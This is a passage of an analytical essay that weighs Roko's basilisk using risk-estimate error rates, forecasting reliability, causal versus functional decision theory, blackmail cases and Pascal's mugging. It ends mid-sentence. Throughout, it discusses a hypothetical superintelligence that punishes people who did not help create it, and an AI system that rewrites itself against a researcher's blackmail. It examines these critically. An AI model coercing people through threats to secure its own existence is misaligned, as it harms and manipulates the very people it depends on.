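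Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the best ones do. Serious errors must be more common than that, since some go unnoticed. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy.

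Safety reports can have hidden flaws too. Before a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States began operating, an influential analysis put the yearly risk that it would destroy the Earth by one mechanism below 2 in a billion. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk it estimated. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the analysis. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed.

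The formula matters even more for smaller estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> for a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. His physics may have been right, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence on its own.

The same applies to someone who rejects the basilisk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that her reasoning contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the basilisk's conclusion has a one in 1,000 chance of being true. Her overall credence should be about one in 100,000, which is a hundred times her original figure. The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose a believer's reasoning makes the conclusion 90% likely, but there is a 50% chance that this reasoning is flawed, in which case the conclusion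 has a probability of 0.1%. His overall credence should be about 45%.

A sceptic can reduce the chance of a mistake by finding independent objections. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it produced would quickly evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed some of the dense stars astronomers can see. If a sceptic has separate objections to premises 4, 5 and 7, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.1%. This assumes that the objections don't share a mistake, for example about how a superintelligence would make decisions.

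The formula's obvious weakness is that people have to guess the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and for the basilisk they have no data to guide them. It also doesn't determine what anyone should do. Ord and colleagues considered the worry that their method might forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answered that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Similarly, a hidden mistake in a sceptic's reasoning might mean that an agent will punish people for failing to help build it, or that it will punish them for helping.

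### Do such numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic: counting similar cases, deducing it from a reliable model, or pointing to a record of good judgement. They argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

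A Sherlock Holmes story illustrates deduction. Holmes says that his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts, and everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. Forecasters have no comparable model of AI. Some assume that a machine as capable as a human would need about as much computing power as a brain, but even if this were true, they could not infer from it whether people would lose control of the machine.

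A forecaster's record does not help much either, because rare events hardly affect it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling which is better with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone who predicts elections very well might therefore overestimate one-in-a-million risks by a factor of ten thousand, and nobody could tell from her record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become forecasters.

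Others have defended using rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, and they had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with whatever judgements experts can offer. Carlsmith prefers an explicit number to a phrase such as "significant risk" because it lets others see more easily where they disagree with him, although he admits that his own central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

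One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't say that restricting AI would probably increase it. They had argued that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a good reason to demand more evidence from advocates of restrictions, but it doesn't justify Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction about what restrictions would do.

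The case against precise numbers is stronger for the basilisk than for extinction. Forecasters can build a record on when AI will reach particular milestones, as Narayanan and Kapoor encourage, and this has some bearing on premise 1, but they can't build one on whether superintelligences carry out old threats. A sceptic's estimate of one in ten million is therefore as hard to check as a believer's 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection concerns public decisions, so a private person may still rely on a guess when she decides what to do with her own money, but she should give other people a better reason if she asks them for money because of the threat.

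### Can physics help?

Physicists face a similar difficulty with string theory, an account of matter and gravity that they have not been able to test directly. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), the philosopher Richard Dawid argues that their trust in it can still have a rational basis. He thinks facts about the research itself can support a theory if they suggest that few alternatives are possible. A successful explanation is much stronger evidence for a theory when hardly any other theories could explain the same data.

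One of the three kinds of support Dawid looks for is that scientists have searched long and hard for an alternative without finding one. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) objects that cautious scientists usually claim only to have the best theory available, and recommends that they deliberately develop rivals to test a theory against. The basilisk does badly by both standards because its rivals are easy to invent, such as an agent that rewards people for staying out of AI or one that has no interest in the past.

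A theory can also gain support by explaining something it was not designed to explain. Supporters of string theory, for example, point to its account of black hole entropy. The closest equivalent here is Roko's discovery that a mechanism meant to explain cooperation might also work for threats. This was surprising, but it connected two ideas and did not explain any independent fact about the world.

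Finally, Dawid considers whether similar theories in the same field later passed their tests. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) questions some of his historical examples. General relativity is presumably one of the successes, but Einstein checked his ideas against the orbit of Mercury while he was developing them, so he was never working without data. Predictions about how superintelligences treat their predecessors have no past successes to support them.

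According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), which applies Dawid's account to a theory of the early universe, the three kinds of support count for little unless a theory has at least two of them. The basilisk has none. Rival agents that fit the available evidence equally well are also easy to invent, which counts against the basilisk because they must all share the same limited credence.

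## Which steps can be judged by reasoning alone?

People can work out what a superintelligence would do if it followed a particular decision rule, even though nobody can watch one decide whether to punish someone. This helps in judging premise 4 (that the agent will follow through) and premise 5 (that people today can predict its policy). Decision theory is little help with the other premises, which mostly concern what will exist and what an agent will want.

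### Why punish what is already done?

Suppose a superintelligence has just come into existence and is considering whether to punish a woman who gave nothing towards building it. It follows causal decision theory, so it looks only at what its acts will cause.

1. She made her decision in the past, so nothing the agent does now can cause her to have decided differently.
2. The agent has therefore gained or lost the same amount from her decision whether or not it punishes her.
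3. Punishing her uses up resources, such as the computing power needed to simulate her.
4. Leaving her alone is therefore better for the agent, by exactly the cost of the punishment.

The same steps apply however badly the agent wanted her help, and they also apply to a reward. The agent might still punish her to frighten people who are alive at the time, or because it values revenge. In those cases the agent gains something from the punishment, so step 4 no longer follows.

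Following causal decision theory can leave people worse off. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. The driver cannot enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the hitchhiker is safe, causal decision theory gives her no reason to pay. She knows this in advance, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her to die. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, people who would refuse to pay lose $990,000 on average, while those who would pay lose about $11,000. A superintelligence that owed its existence to people who expected a reward would be in the same position as the hitchhiker once she reaches the city.

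### How copies change the calculation

Under causal decision theory, both copies in the prisoner's dilemma defect and get $1 instead of $10. Under functional decision theory, the logical decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, they cooperate. An agent that follows this theory chooses the output of its decision procedure, taking into account everything else that runs the same procedure or accurately represents it. Two working calculators will both display 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, although neither causes the other's answer. If the correct answer were different, both displays would be different. Similarly, a copy that imagines itself defecting should imagine the other copy defecting too.

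Cooperating can be the better choice even when the copies are imperfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *r*, cooperating earns $10*r* on average and defecting earns $(15 − 14*r*), so cooperating is better whenever *r* is above 62.5%. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match one's choice 90% of the time. With these payoffs, cooperating with that opponent would earn $9 on average and defecting $2.40.

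Roko applied this reasoning to threats. In LessWrong's explanation of the story of Alice and Bob, Alice reads Bob's code to predict what he will do, so she in effect has a copy of him in her head. If Bob follows causal decision theory, she will see that he would not waste resources punishing her, and she can keep her money. If he follows a logical decision theory, he treats his decision and her prediction as results of the same calculation. When he imagines sparing her, he must also imagine that she foresaw this and paid nothing.

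We can write this as a formula. Let *V* be the value to Bob of Alice's payment and *C* the cost of punishing her. Let *p* be the probability that she pays if his policy is to punish people who don't, and *q* the probability that she pays if his policy is to leave them alone. His average gain from the policy of punishing is then

(*p* − *q*) × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

Under causal decision theory, Bob treats Alice's decision as settled, so *p* equals *q* and punishing her only costs him money. Under a logical decision theory, *p* can be larger than *q*. The table shows results for a payment worth $1,000 to Bob and a punishment that costs him $10.

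| Alice's situation | Chance she pays if Bob would punish | Chance she pays if he would not | Bob's average gain from punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has read his code and gives in to threats | 100% | 0% | $1,000 |
| She has a faint idea of his policy | 3% | 1% | $10.30 |
| She is afraid, but would be just as afraid if he were harmless | 50% | 50% | −$5 |
| She ignores all threats | 0% | 0% | −$10 |

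When punishing takes few resources, even a weak connection between Bob's policy and Alice's behaviour can make punishment worthwhile. The objection that punishment wastes resources therefore can't refute premise 4 unless we know how the agent makes decisions.

### Why fear is not enough

Someone who learns about the basilisk from a forum post is probably in the position of the third Alice. The post would be the same whether the future agent was going to be cruel or harmless, so her fear does not depend on what the agent will do. The agent would therefore benefit from her donation even if it were harmless, and it would gain nothing by punishing her for not donating.

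Yudkowsky made a similar point on Reddit in 2014. An AI that wanted to blackmail people would much prefer that they believe the threat without its having to use any resources to carry it out. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates in the belief that both will. The other player can rule this out only with very detailed knowledge of how her opponent reasons. Yudkowsky thought two AIs might manage this if they knew each other well enough and badly wanted to cooperate. He doubted that any human could, and asked why she would try when success would only give a blackmailer a reason to hurt her.

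He also mentioned other obstacles that he would not describe, in case somebody found a way around the ones he had given. Nobody else can check the undisclosed obstacles, so they add little to the case against the basilisk.

Premise 4 therefore depends partly on premise 5. If people cannot predict an agent's policy, logical decision theory gives the agent no more reason to punish them than causal decision theory does. Someone who accepts premise 4 because of logical decision theory has already assumed much of premise 5, so she should give premise 5 a high probability when she multiplies the probabilities of the seven premises. If she later doubts that people can predict the agent's policy, she should also lower her credence in premise 4.

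*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a dissenting post on the forum, argues that the usual reasons for thinking humans are immune are inconclusive, and that knowing an argument can predictably change how a person behaves. The second point is true, as readers' nightmares in 2010 showed, but it doesn't make *p* larger than *q*, which would require the person's behaviour to depend on what the agent would really do.

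People can sometimes predict a much cleverer agent without seeing its code. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a program that can simulate her each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows little about the program except that it predicts very well, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1. She predicts its move correctly because she knows that it aims to win money and has only one good reply to a 9. A superintelligence's decision to punish would depend on its aims, what it would lose by punishing, and how everyone else responds, and we can't infer these from its intelligence alone.

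### What refusing can achieve

The fourth Alice gives Bob no reason to threaten her, because he would lose something by punishing her and never receive a payment. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

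A victim who follows causal decision theory pays when the letter arrives, because she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this and sends the letter. A victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse to pay even after receiving the letter, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly will never send her one.

An imperfect blackmailer will sometimes threaten people who would refuse to pay. If she demands $1,000, threatens a $1,000,000 loss, and wrongly expects payment in 0.09% of cases, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying. Above an error rate of 0.1%, paying is cheaper, and functional decision theory recommends it. The break-even rate is the amount demanded divided by the threatened loss, so if the loss were a billion times the demand, refusing would be better only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatened fewer than one refuser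 in a billion. Refusing is therefore less reliable than it first appears against the vast punishments in popular versions of the basilisk.

The blackmailer in this example also studies a single victim, whereas Roko's AI would have applied one policy to everyone who knew about existential risks. If enough of them gave in, the policy might benefit the AI overall even though some refused, and the AI might punish those who refused. An agent that could tell people apart would do better to spare anyone threats couldn't influence.

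Soares and Fallenstein describe a harder case, retro blackmail, in which the victim is a wealthy AI system. A researcher has a copy of its original code and a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only after concluding from the code that the system would pay. Before that happens, the system learns of the plan and can rewrite itself to always refuse.

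If the system follows causal decision theory, it turns down the chance to make itself unable to pay. The researcher is studying the old code, which rewriting the present system cannot change. If the virus is coming anyway, a system that cannot pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The system might even spend $49 million to avoid being changed. A logical decision theory leads to the opposite choice, because the old code contains the same reasoning that the system is now going through. If this reasoning ends in a refusal to pay, the researcher can work that out from the code and will withhold the virus.

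Soares and Fallenstein argue that a superintelligence that started with causal decision theory would change its theory only enough to avoid some of these losses. It would have a reason to make itself resist blackmail and cooperate with its copies in future, because changing itself now can cause others to predict it differently later. But it would see no benefit in changing how it responds to predictions that people had already made.

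In Roko's basilisk, people make all the relevant predictions before the AI exists. If Soares and Fallenstein are right, an AI that began with causal decision theory would not punish those people, even after making itself more intelligent, unless it had some motive other than influencing their predictions.

### Objections to logical decision theories

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who is certain never to face a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, she should not pay, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", since she is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. But he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

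*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill, has a more extreme example. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases expected her to take the right box and so put the bomb in the left one. Functional decision theory recommends the left box. Someone disposed to take it saves $100 unless the predictor errs, but here the person can see that she is in a case where the predictor has erred.

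Defenders of the theory judge a way of making decisions by how well it does across all the situations in which others might predict it. Schwarz and MacAskill instead judge an act by whether it is best for the person in front of the boxes. No calculation can settle this disagreement. It matters less for forecasting than for philosophy, because engineers could build an agent even if Schwarz would consider it irrational.

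Another of Schwarz's examples resembles the basilisk even more closely. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. Because he values existing, the theory recommends having children, even though he already exists. Roko's AI would do something similar if it spent resources punishing people so that they would have had a reason to create it.

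Functional decision theory also has a technical difficulty, because an agent who follows it has to compare her options by imagining that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the agent could conclude that refusing would make her rich or that it would ruin her. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such cases, though they point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may be false. Until someone supplies one, people can apply the theory fairly confidently to exact copies, but they cannot calculate *p* and *q* for someone with a vague idea of a future AI.

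MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two perform the same calculation if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, but different calculations if it has the same meaning. He also notes that people can often be predicted without anyone copying their reasoning, for instance if Scots tended to make one choice and the English another. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory ignores such correlations. This is a problem for the theory, but it also makes the basilisk less likely. A person who guesses what a superintelligence will do from general facts about AI is not running its procedure, so the theory would give the superintelligence no reason to confirm her guess by punishing her.

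### Can people stick to a refusal?

A person who has resolved to ignore threats may still give in when she is frightened. An agent that can foresee this will treat her as someone who gives in, and her resolution won't protect her. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests thinking of functional decision theory as a general promise to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. The essay compares this to deciding in the evening to get up early, then getting up despite not feeling like it. Its author believes that people can make such a promise but accepts that whether they could keep it when their lives were at stake is an empirical question.

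The basilisk is easier for people to refuse than mechanical blackmail, because nobody receives a letter with a deadline and a person can refuse just by carrying on as before. Her resolve might still weaken over weeks of worrying, especially if a donation seemed a cheap way to stop.

She might also fear that she adopted her policy too late and an agent would judge her by how she used to think. The essay replies that nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves closely enough for this to matter. That seems true of everyone alive now, but premise 3 assumes that a future agent could reconstruct people in detail. If it could, logical decision theory would give her the same answer as in retro blackmail, provided her earlier self would have reasoned her way to the same policy.

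People can also resist blackmail without any new decision theory. Schwarz points out that someone with enough pride would rather be ruined along with a blackmailer than submit. Refusing would then be her best choice even under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave her alone. A superintelligence could likewise have a taste for revenge, which would give it a reason to punish people whether or not they could have predicted it.

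### Which way will a future AI reason?

All these results show only what an agent would do if it had certain aims and followed a certain decision theory. A future AI's aims and decision theory will depend on how people build and train it. Researchers can test how current language models answer decision problems, but a later system may reason differently.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a superintelligence will follow a logical decision theory, and a 5% chance that, if it does, it will find it worthwhile to punish people for what they did before it existed. She also gives a 1% chance that it will punish them out of revenge. If she treats these two kinds of punishment as mutually exclusive, she should give punishment a 2% chance overall (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.01). Better arguments about decision theory might change the 5%, but the 20% and the 1% are guesses about a system nobody has built.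 Half of the total comes from revenge, and the objection that punishment wastes resources does not apply to an agent that wants revenge for its own sake.

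## Can enormous stakes make up for missing evidence?

Someone who thinks the chance of punishment is 2%, or even one in 100,000, may still feel that she ought to help build the AI, because a donation costs her little and the punishment would be terrible. Blaise Pascal made the best-known argument of this kind in the 17th century. He argued that it is wise to bet on God even if God is unlikely to exist, because believers gain eternal happiness if God exists and give up very little if he doesn't.

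Yudkowsky considered Pascal's wager easy to answer. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he wrote that there are countless possible gods, including a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so pleasing any of these gods has the same infinite expected value, and one can argue that these values cancel out. This many-gods objection is harder to use against a finite reward or punishment, because two finite expected values cancel out only if they are exactly equal.

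### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky therefore imagined a finite threat, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

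The stranger is almost certainly lying, but that may not justify refusing. Yudkowsky considered an AI that measures a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and halves the hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. Describing the stranger's story takes a long program, so its probability is tiny, but raising the number of victims from a million to 3↑↑↑↑3 adds very little to the length. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that maximised expected value might ignore everything else that could happen on Earth and act on very small differences between the probabilities of such stories.

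Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars, but he couldn't state a rule that justified refusing.

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which would be a good bet if the odds stayed the same, but Pascal finds larger promises less believable because he doubts that the man has so much money.

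The mugger claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange. On average, Pascal would get 100 happy days for the one he gives up. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

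If Pascal made a mistake, it was assigning one probability to every possible promise before he knew how large the promise would be. A reader of Roko's post can do the same if she settles on a credence that the AI will punish her and keeps it fixed while she imagines worse and worse punishments.

### Adding an opposed agent

Suppose complying with the basilisk would make a woman worse off by 1 unit, and the punishment would make her worse off by 1,000,000 units. If Roko's agent is the only one she considers, complying is the better choice whenever she thinks the probability of punishment is above one in a million. Few people could honestly claim that the probability is lower than that, given how often careful reasoning contains mistakes.

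But there might also be an opposed agent, which would punish her for complying. Let *p* now be the probability of punishment if she refuses, and *q* the probability of punishment if she complies. Refusing then costs her 1,000,000 × *p* on average, while complying costs 1 + 1,000,000 × *q*. Complying is better only if

(*p* − *q*) × 1,000,000 > 1

So *p* must exceed *q* by more than one in a million. The table shows that when both probabilities are around one in 1,000, a very small change in them can reverse the answer.

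| Chance of punishment for refusing (*p*) | Chance of punishment for complying (*q*) | Average gain from complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 999 units |
| 0.1% | 0.0995% | 4 units |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | −1 unit |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% | −6 units |

No available evidence can settle such small differences. Measuring a rate of about one in 1,000 by counting cases, with a typical error of one in a million, would take roughly a billion cases, and no one has observed any superintelligences.

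Increasing the punishment doesn't help her decide, because it makes the difference between *p* and *q* matter more without showing which is larger. If the punishment is a trillion units instead of a million, a difference of one in a trillion is enough to decide the matter, and nobody can estimate that either. Complying becomes a million times more attractive if *p* is larger, but a million times more dangerous if *q* is larger.

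A promised reward leads to the same condition, where *p* is now the chance that an agent rewards her for helping and *q* is the chance that one rewards her for not helping.

### Which agent is more likely?

Under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter argued that the mugger's threat cancels out because paying might just as easily kill people as save them. The commenter added that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause vast suffering in some world outside our own, but this was no reason to avoid typing it. Another replied that the mugger had at least said he would kill people if he wasn't paid, and people keep their word more often than they would by chance. A third disagreed, because if the mugger really has such powers, he is unlike the people whose honesty we know about, and if he doesn't, he has just told an outrageous lie for profit.

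The claim made by Pascal's mugger is weak evidence, but it is some reason to think that paying is safer than refusing. Roko's basilisk lacks even that, because no superintelligence has told anyone what it wants and Roko had no way of knowing.

The forum member who compared superintelligence with the chess program Stockfish still thought that *p* was larger, partly because the familiar scenario is the one most people have thought of. That might make it a Schelling point, an option that agents settle on without communicating because it stands out. For example, two friends who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main railway station. The member's opponent replied that what stands out to largely clueless humans hardly affects which AI they end up building. The worried member accepted this but thought the scenario's prominence might affect how an AI chose to behave once it existed.

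That is possible, but Roko's post is famous whatever the AI later decides to do, so the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment it describes. An AI that looked up the scenario would also find that most people who knew about it had rejected it.

The worried member also had a better argument. An AI would presumably want to exist, so it makes sense for it to favour people who helped create it, while an agent that punishes them looks contrived. The opponent answered that many different AIs are possible, and making one more likely makes others less likely. If a woman gives money to one laboratory, an AI that a rival laboratory would have built has as much reason to resent the donation as the first laboratory's AI has to welcome it. Giving money to speed up AI in general has the same problem, because it makes any AI that people would have built only later and more carefully less likely.

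The worried member suggested that all AIs without human values might form a coalition, since each would gladly trade human suffering for a better chance of existing. The opponent saw no reason to expect this, because such AIs might differ from one another as much as from AIs that care about people. AIs with roughly human values might even be the largest single group, because failed attempts to give an AI those values would produce AIs with many different values. Some agents might also punish people who give in to extortion, to discourage it. One reader said he had already committed to opposing anyone who helped such extortioners, and the worried member replied that this would matter more if the reader were a superintelligence.

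An AI's wish to exist gives a reason to expect it to favour its creators. But a person choosing today doesn't know which AI that will be, so the wish gives her much less reason to believe that any particular donation would please the AI.

This does not show that *p* and *q* are equal. Someone who knows nothing about two unexplored mountains has no reason to bet that either is higher, but she shouldn't conclude that they are the same height. Similarly, a sceptic can say that she doesn't know whether Roko's agent or its opponent is more likely, but she needs a further argument to show that the two threats cancel out.

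How much this matters depends on how confident she is about the direction. Suppose she is sure that *p* and *q* differ by 0.05 percentage points but doesn't know which is larger. If she thinks both possibilities are equally likely, the expected difference is zero, and she saves 1 unit by refusing. If she is 50.1% confident that *p* is larger, the expected difference is one in a million, and complying breaks even. At 50.2% she should comply. Probably no one could tell from the forum exchange whether it justified 50.2% or 49.8% confidence. Philosophers would call her clueless about which choice is better, and how clueless people should decide is a separate problem.

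### Correcting for rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the trouble begins earlier, when people take a rough estimate of an expected value at face value. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with another that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating website accounted for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. With the same formula and average, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

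Karnofsky wanted people to treat estimates of how much good an action does in a similar way. They should start with a prior, which describes what they expected from such actions before they saw the estimate, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is *X* with an error whose standard deviation is *s*, the adjusted value is

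*X* / (*s*<sup>2</sup> + 1)

In the running example, a woman who gives the punishment a 0.1% probability and ignores opposed agents would estimate that complying is worth 1,000 units to her. But this estimate is very rough. Suppose its error is also 1,000 units, so the true value could easily be 0 or 2,000. The adjusted value is then 1,000 / 1,000,001, or about 0.001 units. That is less than the 1 unit she loses by complying, so she should refuse.

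If the error always grows with the estimate, more extravagant claims count for less. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 has an adjusted value of about 0.1, while an estimate of 1,000,000 with an error of 1,000,000 is adjusted to about 0.000001. This matched Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person should worry us more than an equally unsupported threat to harm 100. He also thought that cutting estimates by a fixed percentage was not cautious enough. Someone who allows a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless still keeps one ten-thousandth of it, so a mugger can compensate by naming a larger number.

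The result depends heavily on the prior, however. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that his bell-curve prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10<sup>22</sup> times less likely than the mean. For a value 1,000 standard deviations away, the factor has more than 200,000 digits. Anyone who starts with this prior has practically ruled out large effects before hearing any argument for them.

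Toby Ord, who had studied how flawed arguments affect estimates of tiny risks, objected in the comments on GiveWell's post that a bell curve is the wrong shape for a case like the mugger's. The mugger either has his powers or he doesn't, so the true value is probably zero, with a small chance of being enormous, and values in between hardly matter.

An example in the reply to Karnofsky shows what difference the shape makes. A donor is considering a charity that invents "metawidgets". She thinks there is a 49.99% chance that her donation is worth nothing, a 50% chance that it is worth 1, and a 0.01% chance that it is worth 100, so its expected value is 0.51. An analyst then reports that it is worth 100. The analyst finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so this report is four times as likely if the value is 100 than if it isn't. The result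 supports Karnofsky, since the expected value rises only to about 0.54. The increase is small because she thought a value of 100 was so unlikely to begin with.

But suppose the best outcome is worth 1,000,000 instead of 100 and she still gives it a 0.01% chance. Her expected value is about 100 before the report and about 400 after it. The adjustment keeps large claims from dominating her estimate only if her prior probabilities fall faster than the claimed values rise.

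Karnofsky accepted that priors are hard to justify and that he trusted his intuitions more than the formula. He recalled that the beer website's rankings changed dramatically when it gave its prior less weight. But he denied that people who lack a good prior may take rough estimates literally, because they can at least remember what their own past actions achieved. Those memories give people some reason to doubt that a small donation will save them from a million units of suffering. The memories are a less reliable guide to how a superintelligence would treat them, since none of their past actions involved one.

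### Other ways to resist tiny probabilities

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason for doubting the mugger in a comment under *Pascal's Mugging*. If a world contains a vast number of people, very few of them can have the power to decide whether all the others live or die. If only one of *N* people has this power, someone who knows nothing else about her place in the world should give herself a 1/*N* chance of being that person. Multiplying *N* lives by 1/*N* gives one life, however large *N* is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. People call this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

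But such low probabilities can leave people unable to learn. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup>) for $5. If someone gives his claim a probability below one in a googolplex, it seems she should keep disbelieving him even after he snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Yudkowsky still found no better prior than one that penalises both leverage and complexity.

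Hanson's penalty does little to weaken the basilisk, which threatens one person with a long punishment rather than a vast crowd. The penalty may even make the basilisk more frightening. If the scenario is true and the AI runs a million copies of a woman, each of whom believes she is making the original choice, nearly everyone in her position is a copy. The penalty makes it unlikely that she is the original, so she should suspect that she is already a copy under the AI's control.

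Another remedy is to deny that value can grow without limit. In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger can always offer Pascal enough because Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number, so that 2,000 are exactly twice as good as 1,000. If no outcome could be worse than losing 10,000 units of value, someone who would lose 1 unit by complying could ignore any threat with a probability below one in 10,000. But they would need a reason to set the limit there rather than above a million. A limit also oddly implies that when a punishment is already close to it, doubling the punishment's length makes it hardly any worse, though it might seem much worse to the person being punished.

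The philosopher Bradley Monton recommends ignoring an outcome when its probability is small enough. He gives an example of what might happen otherwise. A stranger hands you a baby and asks you to torture it, saying this will prevent the suffering of a great many creatures in a distant galaxy. If any probability above zero counts, and the stranger can name as many creatures as he likes, you will eventually have to agree.

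Most of us ignore very unlikely dangers, but this habit is hard to turn into a rule. Suppose a driver ignores every risk below one in a million, and each trip has a one in 2 million chance of killing her. She will never wear a seat belt. Yet if she makes two trips a day for 55 years, her chance of dying in a crash is about 2%. Whether the risk is small enough to ignore depends on whether she considers one trip or all of them.

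Astronomers would also have to stop looking for very large asteroids if they ignored every risk of one in a million or less. According to *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, which is a one in a million chance per century. People spent roughly $100 million on searches that ruled out an imminent one. The spending seems sensible despite the tiny probability, because the estimate rested on evidence about past impacts and nobody had any reason to think that searching would make an impact more likely.

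### The case for following expected value

Some philosophers think that every way of avoiding the mugger's conclusion is worse than accepting it. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the problem with a story about a dying woman who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing, which seems a good trade. He then keeps offering ten times as many years for another 0.1% reduction in the chance of success, and each trade seems good for the same reason. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, but its chance of working is below one in 10<sup>21</sup>, so she will almost certainly die that night.

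Each exchange looked like an improvement, but the final ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory must do one of three unattractive things:

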